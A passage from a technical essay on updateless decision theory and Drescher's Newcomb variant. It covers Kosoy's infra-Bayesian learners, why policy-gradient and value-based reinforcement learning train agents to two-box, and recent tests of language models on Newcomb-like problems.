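Soto expanded his criticism in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), which is mainly about whether updateless AI systems would avoid destructive conflicts. An agent that lets its acts depend on what it learns can respond to the facts, but others who foresee this can take advantage of it. Drescher's agent loses $999,000 because its act depends on the forecast, but in many other situations it would be foolish to ignore the result of a calculation.

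Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on all the information, then so does the agent's act. If it doesn't, the agent must have made the decision in advance, without knowing which information would turn out to be useful.

Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, since they respond to it as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said his point was about how the earlier self decides what to want. There is no rule, independent of an agent's beliefs, for when its acts should depend on a piece of information. Agents that start with different beliefs will choose different policies, and these may clash.

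One commenter proposed that the agent should update on what it computes but not on what it observes. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it would still one-box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. But Drescher's agent already works this way, and it gets $1,000. The commenter was willing to accept some losses of this kind, and noted that an agent that foresees such a problem can commit itself in advance. Soto doubted that this would be enough, since the agent would have to choose its commitment before it had thought much about anything. He also denied that there is a sharp line between computing and observing, much as Drescher had done with his theorem-prover example.

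### Later proposals

Later work has looked for a middle way between an agent that keeps its first beliefs forever and one that acts on everything it knows. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong topic page last edited in May 2026, describes one such family of theories, which let an agent change some of the probabilities it uses to judge policies without fully updating on all its evidence. Demski defended a version in August 2024 and published a related theory, Geometric UDT, in November 2025.

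Demski and colleagues propose a test for deciding which information to use. In their version of counterfactual mugging, the agent is asked to pay $10 if a coin lands heads, and the reward is $100 if it lands tails. The coin is biased, and the agent first sees practice tosses that suggest, say, a 95% chance of heads.

If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular practice tosses, the agent should use them. Paying is worth it only if the chance of heads is below 10/11 (about 91%), and the tosses suggest it is higher, so the agent should refuse. But if the predictor considers what the agent would do after every possible series of practice tosses, the agent should ignore them. Averaged over all the biases the coin might have had, heads and tails are equally likely, and a policy of paying is worth $45. So the agent should use a piece of information if the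 predictor's reasoning also takes it into account, and ignore it otherwise.

If this test worked for calculations, it would suit Drescher's problem better than a cut-off in time. The agent could use any mathematics the predictor also uses to predict what the agent will do, no matter when the agent learned it. The agent would leave out the forecast itself, since the predictor doesn't have the forecast while making it.

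Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to extend the test in this way. With coin tosses, one can list the possible observations. When an agent thinks for longer, all its probabilities may shift a little, so they propose treating its complete set of beliefs as the observation. But a statement that lists all of an inductor's current prices is far longer than any statement it has priced so far, so the inductor has no probability for it. Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction extends the inductor's beliefs to such long statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this extension and a few further conditions would yield a workable UDT for agents with limited computing power. They describe the version that Soto and Demski built earlier as not very good.

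In *Coherent Care*, a later essay that defends UDT against CDT and EDT, Demski still counts the need for a prior as a disadvantage. CDT and EDT need only the agent's current beliefs, while UDT also needs a prior, which the description of a problem doesn't supply. Demski asks which mathematical truths the prior should include. In Drescher's problem, a UDT agent one-boxes only if its prior leaves out the output of the predictor's program but includes enough to show that the predictor can follow the agent's choice.

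## What repeated encounters with the predictor teach

Demski asks what a UDT agent's prior should include, while Kosoy starts by asking how an agent could know how the predictor behaves. A realistic agent would have to learn this, which normally takes more than one encounter.

### Learning and deciding together

Finnveden (2019), in *Formalising decision theory is hard*, warned that even people who agree on the right answers to Newcomb-like problems have no formal theory that yields all of them. In the comments, Kosoy blamed an assumption shared by philosophers and MIRI's researchers that one can settle what the agent believes about the world and then ask separately how it should choose. But each decision theory requires a different kind of belief. EDT requires a probability distribution, CDT a network of physical causes, and FDT a network that includes logical dependence. Kosoy objected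 that a kind of model is meaningful only if there is a way to learn models of that kind. If no experience could tell an agent which of two networks is correct, a theory that depends on the difference is of little use to it.

Kosoy therefore turns the ordinary Newcomb's problem into a series of rounds. The agent chooses, sees what it got, and faces the boxes again. It gets $1,000,000 in rounds where it one-boxes and $1,000 in rounds where it two-boxes, so an agent that learns from reward comes to one-box. This is surprising because such an agent seems to follow CDT. In its model, it sets its own actions freely and everything else is an effect of them. But it infers those effects from which outcomes tend to follow its actions, so it comes to believe that taking one box makes the money appear.

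Repetition alone doesn't solve Drescher's problem. Garrabrant's work and related research had already shown that an agent can learn to two-box if the predictor is too weak to foresee the agent's experiments, and ordinary reward-based training can have the same result. When Demski asked about a slow predictor, Kosoy answered that the outcome depends on what the predictor responds to. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent can model it completely and discover that one-boxing for long enough leads to full boxes. But the agent ends up two-boxing if the predictor only analyses the agent's source code.

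Kosoy doubted that a problem with such a code-reading predictor is fair. As a half-serious example, she imagined a "predictor" consisting of a single instruction to defect, with a note in the code explaining that it defects only because it knows you will. Demski agreed that an agent shouldn't care about a predictor that weak.

### Partial hypotheses and guaranteed payoffs

Kosoy's own construction uses a predictor between these extremes and an agent that learns *partial hypotheses*. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she explained partial hypotheses with an endless row of bits. A full hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the row. A partial hypothesis might specify only that every second bit is 0. The other bits could be anything, even a sequence that no computer can produce. Mathematically, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions in which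 every second bit is certain to be 0.

An agent needs hypotheses that describe only part of the world, because it can't hold a complete model of a world that contains something as complicated as itself, such as a predictor that models the agent. With these hypotheses, the agent can still learn some regularities in how the predictor behaves without describing the rest.

A partial hypothesis doesn't give a policy a single expected payoff, since different distributions in the set may give different ones. The agent uses the lowest:

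guaranteed payoff of a policy = the smallest expected payoff under any distribution in the set.

It then looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed payoff. Kosoy and Alex Appel built a theory called infra-Bayesianism on this rule. Its main guarantee is that if one of the agent's partial hypotheses is true, and the agent can learn it without doing irreversible damage, the agent's average payoff will in the long run approach at least what that hypothesis guarantees. A hypothesis with a lower guarantee may also be true, but it won't determine how the agent ends up behaving.

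Kosoy illustrated this with a blackmail problem. Suppose that termites infest a house in 1% of rounds and do $1 million of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the owner, sends a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these statements is true:

- there are no termites, and the owner will pay;
- there are termites, and the owner will not pay.

An owner who pays on receiving a letter never finds termites afterwards. The hypothesis "if I get a letter and pay, there will be no termites" therefore fits everything the owner sees. But it guarantees very little, because it allows the owner to get termites without receiving a letter, and in the worst case this happens every round and loses the owner $1 million each time. The hypothesis "termites come 1% of the time, whatever I do" guarantees that an owner who never pays will lose no more than $10,000 on average.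 The owner therefore learns to refuse. This is also the better policy, since owners who pay lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average.

### A predictor that sees the agent's state

For Drescher's problem, Kosoy gives the agent two parts. A learning program, the core, makes the choices. It has access to a computer, the envelope, on which it can run other programs. The core treats the computer as part of its surroundings, so starting a program is one more action whose consequences it can learn. Kosoy described the set-up as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but it works the same way with boxes:

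1. At the start of a round, the predictor sees the agent's state, including any random bits it will use. It already knows the rest of the agent's code.
2. The predictor tries to simulate the agent's choice. It succeeds if the agent runs no program that is too expensive for the predictor.
3. If it succeeds, it fills the large box if and only if the simulated agent one-boxes. If it fails, its forecast may be wrong. In the simplest version, it then assumes two-boxing and leaves the box empty.
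4. The agent runs whatever programs it likes, chooses, and sees its payoff. All its programs stop before the next round.

Like Nesov's agent, this agent as a whole can be far more powerful than the predictor, but the predictor can follow its reasoning in any round when the agent doesn't use the computer.

The agent can learn the partial hypothesis that the large box is full whenever it one-boxes without running any heavy computation. The hypothesis doesn't specify what happens if the agent does anything else. By one-boxing without heavy computation, the agent guarantees itself $1,000,000 a round.

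The agent can also learn an exact model of the predictor if it observes its own state. The model is the rule that turns each state of the agent into a forecast, and an agent that knows this rule can work out the forecast before choosing, as in Drescher's problem. But the rule doesn't determine which states the agent will be in. In the worst case, the predictor forecasts two-boxing for all of them. The opaque box is then always empty, and the agent's best choice is to take both boxes.

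| Hypothesis | What it leaves open | Best policy | Guaranteed payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If I run nothing expensive and one-box, the box is full" | what happens if the agent does anything else | run nothing expensive and one-box | $1,000,000 |
| Exact rule from the agent's states to forecasts | which states the agent will be in | two-box | $1,000 |

Both hypotheses are true, and the agent may learn both. The long-run promise applies to each of them, so the agent's average must approach at least $1,000,000. If the predictor can't be exploited, no policy earns more than that, and the agent settles on one-boxing. Knowing more about the predictor doesn't reduce the agent's earnings, because the extra knowledge comes with a lower guarantee.

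The agent can discover the better policy because the predictor sees its state and random bits before each forecast. If the agent experiments with one-boxing without doing much computation, the predictor foresees the choice and the box is full in the same round.

The construction requires the agent to treat it as a real possibility that merely running a program could affect the world outside the computer. Kosoy considers this realistic, but it has a drawback, and she suggests that the agent start out expecting few such effects.

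In a later formulation, the predictor analyzes the agent's state weakly and fills the box only if that analysis confirms that the agent will one-box. An agent with a weak enough core learns not to consult the resource-intensive computation, because consulting it makes the agent harder to predict. Kosoy says such agents can learn whether it is better to predict or to be predictable.

The core has to be simple enough for the predictor to simulate. If it needed ten million steps to choose, a predictor limited to a million could not simulate it, even if the agent never used the computer. Kosoy thinks some such requirement is unavoidable, because something too weak would not count as a predictor. This brings back part of the difficulty with policy selection, since a designer has to choose how much the core can compute instead of how early the agent selects its policy. But once the core is weak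 enough, the agent learns from experience which calculations to avoid, so nobody has to work that out in advance.

### Proofs and a first implementation

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* later treated the ordinary Newcomb's problem more exactly, using a model of repeated encounters with a perfect predictor. The model assumes nothing about the forecast in each round, but treats any act that contradicts the forecast as impossible. Kosoy had earlier represented this impossibility as an infinite reward for proving the predictor wrong. Since the predictor is never wrong, the agent never learns that the reward doesn't exist.

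An impossible outcome, or an infinitely good one, can't be the worst case. The worst remaining case for an agent that one-boxes is that the predictor foresaw it and filled the box, so one-boxing guarantees $1,000,000. Two-boxing guarantees only $1,000, because in the worst case the box is empty. An agent that has this model among its hypotheses must therefore learn to one-box to do nearly as well as possible.

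The method fails in Drescher's version with transparent boxes, where the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the large box full. Suppose the agent would one-box in that case but considers the possibility that the predictor expects it to two-box. The large box would then be empty in every round, and the agent could never prove the forecast wrong. This is the worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer a policy of one-boxing on a full box.

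A little noise removes this difficulty. If the box is full 1% of the time even when the predictor expects two-boxing, an agent that one-boxes whenever it sees a full box will eventually prove that forecast wrong. The probability that it never sees a full box in 500 such rounds is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* shows that, with such noise, the right policy wins if there are enough rounds.

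This is relevant to Drescher's problem because an agent that simulates the predictor before every choice is in much the same position as one that looks into an open box. Kosoy's agent avoids this by learning not to run the simulation.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind. They tested it on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box and $10 or nothing in the large one. With these payoffs, one-boxing earns more on average if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent switched to one-boxing at that threshold. Because the researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and the predictor read its policy directly, the test shows that the decision rule works on this problem but not that an agent can learn what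 the predictor does. The agent also couldn't simulate the predictor.

Another of their experiments shows that choosing by guaranteed payoff can lower an agent's score. The agent repeatedly picked one of two options, and in some worlds the higher-scoring option carried a small risk of losing 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were safe, the cautious agent, which chose by guaranteed payoff, typically fell 39.6 points short of the best policy, compared with 0.4 for an ordinary agent that knew how common safe worlds were. When 99% were risky but the ordinary agent believed that 99% were safe, it typically fell 609.6 points short and the cautious agent 9.6. The cautious rule suits Drescher's problem because the policy with the best guarantee also earns the most.

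### An agent that cares little about the next round

Demski objected that learning from repeated encounters may not be enough if the agent discounts the future steeply. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, and the large box is full now. If the agent two-boxes, it gains $1,000. In the next round it finds the large box empty and gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, a loss of $999,000. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar in the next round. Two-boxing pays only if

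$1,000 > d × $999,000,

which means that d is below about 0.001. If the agent goes on two-boxing, it loses $999,000 in every later round as well, but this barely changes the threshold, because an agent with so small a d gives later rounds almost no weight.

Few agents would discount this steeply unless the encounters were far apart. An agent that discounts by 5% a year would two-box only if the next round were about 135 years away. One that halves the value of a dollar for each day of delay would two-box if the next round were ten days away.

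Kosoy answered that such an agent *should* two-box, because it prefers a small gain now to a large one later. With d = 0.0005, the agent at the start values always one-boxing at about $1,000,500 and always two-boxing at about $1,001,000. If the agent could commit itself in a way the predictor would see, it would take both boxes now and promise to take one next time.

Demski thought this showed that something had gone wrong. In each round the agent wants to two-box now and one-box from the next round on, but when the next round comes, it wants to two-box again. He compared this to hyperbolic discounting, a way of valuing the future that leads people to make plans and then abandon them when the time comes. He also denied that steep discounting explains the whole problem. If the predictor were right even in the first round, which Kosoy disputed, always one-boxing would still be worth about $1,000,500,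 compared with about $1,000 for always two-boxing.

Demski suggested that the two-boxer can regret not following the one-boxing strategy. In learning theory, regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned with the best policy. A two-boxer has no regret if the prediction is held fixed, but it has $999,000 of regret compared with an agent whose one-boxing the predictor foresaw. Demski thought a proper definition of this second kind of regret would allow a learner to one-box, but he didn't have such a definition.

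### The last round

A patient agent faces a similar problem if it knows which encounter will be its last. It has a reason to take both boxes then, because no later rounds depend on its choice. Demski pointed out that even a weak predictor can foresee this and leave the box empty, so the agent does worse than a predictable one-boxer.

The problem then spreads to earlier rounds. Suppose there are ten rounds. If the predictor will expect two-boxing in round 10 whatever happens before, one-boxing in round 9 can't change that prediction, so the agent two-boxes in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The agent gets $10,000 in total, whereas a consistent one-boxer would get $10 million.

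This requires a predictor that reasons about the agent's incentives. A predictor that only expects the agent to repeat its last choice would still fill the box in round 10 after nine rounds of one-boxing. If it also filled the box in round 1, the agent could two-box in round 10 alone and collect a total of $10,001,000.

Kosoy replied that the agents worth studying start out ignorant and need many rounds to learn, so they must care about the distant future. Her results therefore concern what happens as the discount factor d approaches 1. This is a good reason to set aside agents that discount steeply, but it doesn't address an agent that has already learned how the predictor works and knows that the next round is the last. Kosoy later acknowledged a related difficulty in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players know when the game will end, constant defection is the only equilibrium,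 although with many rounds a player who copies the other's last move would gain very little by switching strategies.

The last round is less of a problem if the predictor sees the agent's state, because the forecast then doesn't depend only on earlier choices. Demski agreed that, with a perfect predictor, a learning agent does well however steeply it discounts. But if the agent knows both its current state and the exact rule for the forecast, it can calculate that the box is full and that taking the small box as well would bring another $1,000. In earlier rounds the exact rule guaranteed little because later states were unknown, but the last round has no later states. This is Drescher's original problem again, and a guarantee about long-run averages doesn't determine what the agent will do.

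### Practising on smaller problems

Demski's own proposal lets an agent learn without meeting the predictor at all. Someone who knows the rules of chess can improve by playing against themselves, and he thinks an agent can learn about predictors in a similar way. The agent receives the source code for the whole problem, including the predictor, itself and the payoffs. It then works as follows:

1. It spends the first part of its thinking time on smaller problems of the same general kind, chosen at random.
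2. It treats each one as a separate problem and tries only to get the highest score in it.
3. It notices which ways of deciding score well. In some problems, it does better if it settles its choice early, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning.
4. It applies what it has learned to the actual problem, and can commit itself to an act while it is still refining its probabilities.

The agent doesn't need to care about later rounds, because no practice problem affects the score in another. It learns to decide early because that earns more within a single problem. This would help in the last encounter and when the agent steeply discounts future rewards, provided the predictor can also work out what the agent will do.

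Timing is still a difficulty, as Demski recognised. If the predictor can follow only the first million steps of the agent's thinking, and the agent needs ten million steps of practice to learn that it should decide early, the agent learns this too late, and its best option is then probably to two-box. A predictor that practises on small problems of its own might foresee what the agent will learn, but only if those problems are similar enough to the real one.

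Kosoy found the idea of an early decision fairly reasonable, and offered her construction with the state-reading predictor as a way to implement it. She has since moved closer to Demski's view that an agent can treat a single encounter as one of a series by thinking through similar cases. In her later theory, the agent learns partly through thought experiments, and the computing power available for them plays the role of time. But she doubts that the agent needs formal logic for this, and would rather let it learn which ways of reasoning work.

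She also proposed studying a population of learning agents that meet in pairs, read each other's source code and play. Each agent would meet a given partner only once, but it could learn from its other encounters how a program's code relates to its behavior. Kosoy believes a solution for such agents exists, but says she has only vague ideas about how to find it.

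## Why ordinary training teaches an agent to take both boxes

Kosoy's learner can learn to one-box because it compares whole policies by what they guarantee. Most systems that learn from reward compare single acts, and make an act more likely if it earned more than the alternatives in the same situation. An agent that knows what is in the large box always earns $1,000 more by two-boxing, so this training teaches it to two-box, even though its reward falls from about $1,000,000 to $1,000 as it learns.

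### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent goes through a task many times. In each run, or episode, it acts and receives a reward, and the training algorithm changes its policy to make well-rewarded acts more likely. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of the acts directly. Value-based methods estimate how much reward each act brings in each situation, and the agent then mostly takes the act with the highest estimate. With either method, the agent has to try other acts now and then to learn what reward they bring. Aryal and colleagues point out that researchers usually assume a fixed environment, which may respond to the agent's acts but not to its policy. A predictor violates this assumption.

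### How the reward falls while the agent learns

Suppose a developer trains an agent on Drescher's problem. In each episode the agent simulates the predictor, so it knows what is in the large box before it chooses. It two-boxes if the box is empty and one-boxes with probability q if the box is full. Training adjusts q. The predictor can't follow the agent's whole calculation, but it can read the short part of the program that sets q, and it fills the box with probability q.

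An episode can end in three ways:

- the box is full and the agent one-boxes, with probability q × q, for $1,000,000;
- the box is full and the agent two-boxes, with probability q × (1 − q), for $1,001,000;
- the box is empty and the agent two-boxes, with probability 1 − q, for $1,000.

The average reward is therefore

1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q²).

It rises from $1,000 when q is 0 to $1,000,000 when q is 1, and its slope is 1,000,000 − 2,000q.

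Changing q affects the reward through the agent's own act and through the predictor's response. To separate the two effects, let f be the probability that the predictor fills the box. The average reward is then

f × (1,001,000 − 1,000q) + (1 − f) × 1,000.

The act term is the rate at which the reward changes when q rises and f stays the same. It is −1,000f, which equals −1,000q because f equals q. The predictor term is the rate at which the reward changes when f rises and q stays the same, which is 1,000,000 − 1,000q. The whole slope is the sum of these two terms.

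| q | Average reward | Act term | Predictor term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | −1,000 | 999,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,190 | −900 | 999,100 |
| 0.5 | $500,750 | −500 | 999,500 |
| 0.1 | $100,990 | −100 | 999,900 |
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

A standard policy-gradient update contains only the act term. The simplest such method, REINFORCE, multiplies each episode's reward by the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen act's probability changes with q. That rate is 1/q for one-boxing and −1/(1 − q) for two-boxing. Episodes with an empty box add nothing, because q plays no part in the choice there. The average update is

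q × [q × 1,000,000 × 1/q − (1 − q) × 1,001,000 × 1/(1 − q)] = −1,000q.

The predictor term is missing because every episode in a batch comes from the same policy. Suppose q is 0.9 and the batch has 1,000 episodes. About 900 of the boxes are full. The agent one-boxes on about 810 of these, getting $1,000,000 each time, and two-boxes on about 90, getting $1,001,000 each time. The two-boxing episodes did better, so the algorithm lowers q. Nothing in the batch shows that the predictor would have filled fewer boxes for an agent with a lower q. Once q has fallen to 0.8, the average reward is about $800,000, almost $100,000 less than before.

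The updates shrink as q falls, since the agent finds fewer full boxes to learn from, but they never change direction. So q approaches 0 and the reward approaches $1,000. An agent with q at exactly 1 would stay there, but only because it never tries two-boxing.

Many algorithms subtract a baseline, such as the batch average, from each reward. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested that training without a baseline might favour policies that coincide with favourable environments. Here, omitting the baseline doesn't change the average update. Without a baseline, each million-dollar episode strongly reinforces whatever the agent did, but on average the pushes towards one-boxing and two-boxing cancel out except for the $1,000 difference in reward.

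This result doesn't depend on the agent's computing power. A commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 LessWrong post, gives a shorter derivation for an agent that can't see the prediction. Let p be the agent's probability of one-boxing, and let x be 1 if it one-boxes in a given episode and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is 10p − x. All episodes in a batch have the same p, so the ones with x = 0 score higher and the algorithm lowers p. The agent then loses ten times as much expected reward from the lower p as it gains from one-boxing less often.

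### Training against a frozen predictor

Taking both boxes is the correct lesson if the predictor doesn't respond to changes in the agent. Suppose the predictor studied an earlier version of the agent that always one-boxed, and the developer doesn't update the predictor during training. It fills the box every time, so the average reward is 1,001,000 − 1,000q. The slope now consists only of the act term, and training raises the reward from $1,000,000 to $1,001,000 by teaching the agent to exploit the predictor's mistake. If the developer then lets the predictor study the new version, the reward drops to $1,000.

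*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies environments that change with the policy. The developer repeatedly optimises the policy against the current environment, then lets the environment respond. The paper shows that, under reasonable assumptions, this retraining leads to a "performatively stable" policy, one that is optimal in the environment it produces.

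Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this stable policy with a performatively optimal one, which earns the most after the environment has responded. In Newcomb's problem, the stable policy is q = 0 and the optimal one is q = 1, which earns $999,000 more. A developer who tests each new policy only against the old predictor would record the move to two-boxing as an improvement.

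### Value-based agents and ratifiable policies

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, a 2021 paper by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, proves the corresponding theorem for value-based agents. It studies decision processes in which rewards and later situations can depend on the agent's policy as well as its acts. In one example, a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, and careful driving may do better. But if other drivers know that all such cars are careful, they may start cutting them off. The daily experiment doesn't capture this response, just as a batch of episodes doesn't capture the predictor's response.

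In one version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing, where p is the agent's own probability of one-boxing. Two-boxing pays 15 with probability p and otherwise 5. For any fixed p, two-boxing pays 5 more on average, but the agent's average reward is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is to one-box every time.

A policy is ratifiable if its acts are still the best ones given that the agent follows it. Under the theorem, an agent can settle only on a ratifiable policy, at least in situations it meets infinitely often, if two conditions hold. First, in the long run, the agent must almost always take the act with the highest estimated value. Second, if its policy settles down, its estimates must approach the true values under that policy. Bell and colleagues show that common methods such as Q-learning and SARSA meet the second condition if the environment responds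 continuously to the policy, the agent keeps exploring, and the learning rates are suitable.

The proof idea is short:

1. Suppose the agent settles on a policy that isn't ratifiable, so in some situation it keeps taking an act that earns less than another act would.
2. Its estimates approach the true values under this policy, so they eventually show that the other act is better.
3. The agent then almost always takes the other act.
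4. It has therefore not settled on the original policy, which contradicts step 1.

Suppose that the trained agent in Drescher's problem settles on some probability q above 0 of one-boxing when it sees a full box. The predictor then keeps filling the box some of the time, so the agent sees a full box infinitely often. By the theorem, its choice there must be the best one given its policy. Two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000, so q must be 0, which contradicts the assumption. The agent can therefore settle only on two-boxing.

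The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent will settle on any policy. In Death in Damascus, you choose between two cities and die if Death, who has predicted your policy, is in the same one. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that almost always takes the act with the highest estimate can't settle on that policy, so it keeps switching. Bell and colleagues also tested softmax agents, which take acts with higher estimates more often and gradually become less random. In a variant where one city is less dangerous, the best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go there two-thirds of the time. In experiments with 20,000 or more runs for each rate of decline in randomness, the agents reliably found this policy if the decline was slow enough.

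Training went worse in a game of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent chose its moves with the same probabilities as the agent and the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning. Neither softmax agents nor agents that explored 1% of the time settled on a policy in the runs shown, though Bell and colleagues could not prove that they never would. Agents have no reason to cycle like this in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing pays more whatever the policy is.

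The theorem also requires exploration, because an agent that stops trying two-boxing may one-box forever. Bell and colleagues call such an agent's policy weakly ratifiable, which means only that all the acts the agent does take earn the same amount. Any policy that always takes the same act meets this condition.

### When simulating the predictor changes what the agent learns

These results assume that the predictor forecasts how *often* the agent one-boxes. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, it forecasts the act itself, including the outcome of any random choice. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary decision process if the predictor's accuracy is fixed, so standard methods work. If the predictor is accurate enough, the agent learns to one-box, as in Kosoy's series of rounds.

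If the same agent simulates the predictor before it chooses, it estimates the payoff of each choice separately for a full box and an empty one. As long as the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, the agent finds that two-boxing pays $1,000 more either way. It therefore learns to two-box, and the predictor comes to leave the box empty. In this version, the agent would have learned to one-box without its extra computing power, which was Drescher's complaint.

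### Training that would reward one-boxing

The developer can change the result by including the predictor's response in the comparison. How well this works depends on what the predictor can detect.

One way is to score whole policies. Suppose the developer makes one variant of the agent with q = 0.91 and another with q = 0.89, and lets the predictor study each before forecasting. The first variant earns $19,964 more on average, so selection favours it. If the predictor can't tell them apart and fills the box 90% of the time for both, the first variant earns $18 less on average.

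A weak predictor may detect only part of the difference between the variants. If it detects 1%, it fills the box 90.01% of the time for one variant and 89.99% for the other. The variant that one-boxes more often earns about $182 more per episode on average, but this is hard to notice because rewards vary by about $300,000 from one episode to the next. To make the difference in average reward three times its standard error, the developer needs about 4,000 episodes per variant if the predictor detects the whole difference between them, and nearly 50 million if it detects 1%. Selection also can't reward one-boxing that results from reasoning too complicated for the predictor to follow.

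Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners assign values to policies and end up with the one that has the highest average reward. Commenters on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* suggested evolution strategies. These methods make small random changes to an agent's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and then move the weights towards the changes that scored well. One commenter argued that this would teach an agent to pay in Parfit's hitchhiker, where an EDT agent that is already in town refuses. For the same reason, it could teach Drescher's agent to take only one box even when it knows that box is full, as UDT and FDT recommend.

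Another way is to let each episode cover several predictions, so that a choice can affect later ones. Suppose the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of the agent's last 10,000 choices with a full box in which it one-boxed. This predictor needs only a record of the agent's choices and doesn't have to understand its reasoning. One-boxing once more raises the probability by 1/10,000, which is worth about $100 in each later round. If 100 rounds remain in the episode, one-boxing now costs $1,000 and earns about $10,000 later. If fewer than ten remain, two-boxing earns more. If every episode has only one round, the algorithm never counts the later gain, even though the agent's choices affect its rewards in later episodes.

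The developer could also add the predictor term to the update. At q = 0.9 this term is 999,100, compared with −900 for the act term, so the agent would quickly learn to one-box. To calculate the predictor term, the developer needs to know how the forecast changes with q, and the forecast has to change gradually. Bell and colleagues think a gradual response is realistic because a predictor that can't work out the exact probabilities from the agent's code can estimate them by sampling.

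The method fails when the predictor fills the box only if q is at least 0.95. A small change in q almost never alters the forecast, so the predictor term is zero on both sides of the threshold. An agent that starts at q = 0.97 drifts down until it falls below 0.95. The box is then always empty, so the agent earns $1,000 and learns nothing more, although it would still one-box almost 95% of the time if it found the box full.

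Chen and Huang estimate the full slope without looking inside the environment. Their algorithm tries slightly different policies, lets the environment respond to each, and compares the results. They prove that it finds the optimal policy in a reasonable amount of time if the environment responds smoothly, every situation keeps arising often enough, and a bonus for random behaviour is large compared with the environment's response. Drescher's problem doesn't meet the second condition, because a full box never comes up when q is 0, so the guarantee doesn't cover it even though the full slope always points towards one-boxing.

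Finally, the reward may come from an overseer's judgement instead of the boxes. Oesterheld (2019) shows that when an overseer scores acts by their expected value, the overseer's decision theory can determine what the agent does. An overseer who knows the contents of the large box would score two-boxing $1,000 higher under either CDT or EDT. To teach one-boxing, the overseer would have to score the agent's policy by its expected value before the forecast was made.

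### What language models say about Newcomb's problem

Language models mostly favour one-boxing when researchers ask them. One might have expected some to favour two-boxing, because developers train them on large amounts of text and then usually apply reinforcement learning.

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to a summary in *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a post from early 2026, they found that models that reasoned better about decision theory were more likely to one-box, as were models that did better on general tests of ability. In an informal test from June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, every model tested chose one box. DeepSeek-R1's stated reason was that it is deterministic, so a predictor with a model of its reasoning would foresee its choice.

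In the early 2026 post, all seven models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, one-boxed. The author then reduced the large prize to $1,001. With a 99% predictor, this makes one-boxing worth $990.99 on average and two-boxing $1,010.01. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes, but Grok calculated the same averages and still took one. In the smoking lesion problem, all the models that answered chose to smoke, which fits FDT better than the simplest form of EDT. The test used only a few prompts, and the author warns that their wording may have influenced the answers.

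The 2024 dataset has since grown into a benchmark called DTBench. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes 407 multiple-choice questions that test whether a model reasons correctly about predictors and copies, and 130 more about its attitudes, such as whether it would one-box. The attitude questions aren't scored because they have no agreed answers. The research group Epoch AI reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 correctly, while random guessing scores 40%. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, varied the stories and payoffs automatically. The models it tested scored 93.8% on questions about EDT but only 48.7% on questions about CDT.

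These tests describe a predictor in words but don't give the model the predictor's program to run before it chooses, so they don't test Drescher's problem. The closest is a sample question that *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes, which asks whether Alice should buy and wear a sleep mask before she plays the version with transparent boxes. If Alice follows EDT, the mask can be worth a great deal, because she one-boxes only if she can't see the contents. The question tests whether a model understands that knowing the contents can lose Alice money, but it doesn't show what the model would do if it had calculated the contents itself.

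### Training a language model against its own copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* tested the effect of reinforcement learning by training Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 32 versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. In one version, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. In most versions, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1.

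This game has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The small box holds 1 point, the large box holds 2 points or nothing, and the player gives up 1 point to play. The copy acts as a predictor that fills the large box with the same probability that the player one-boxes.

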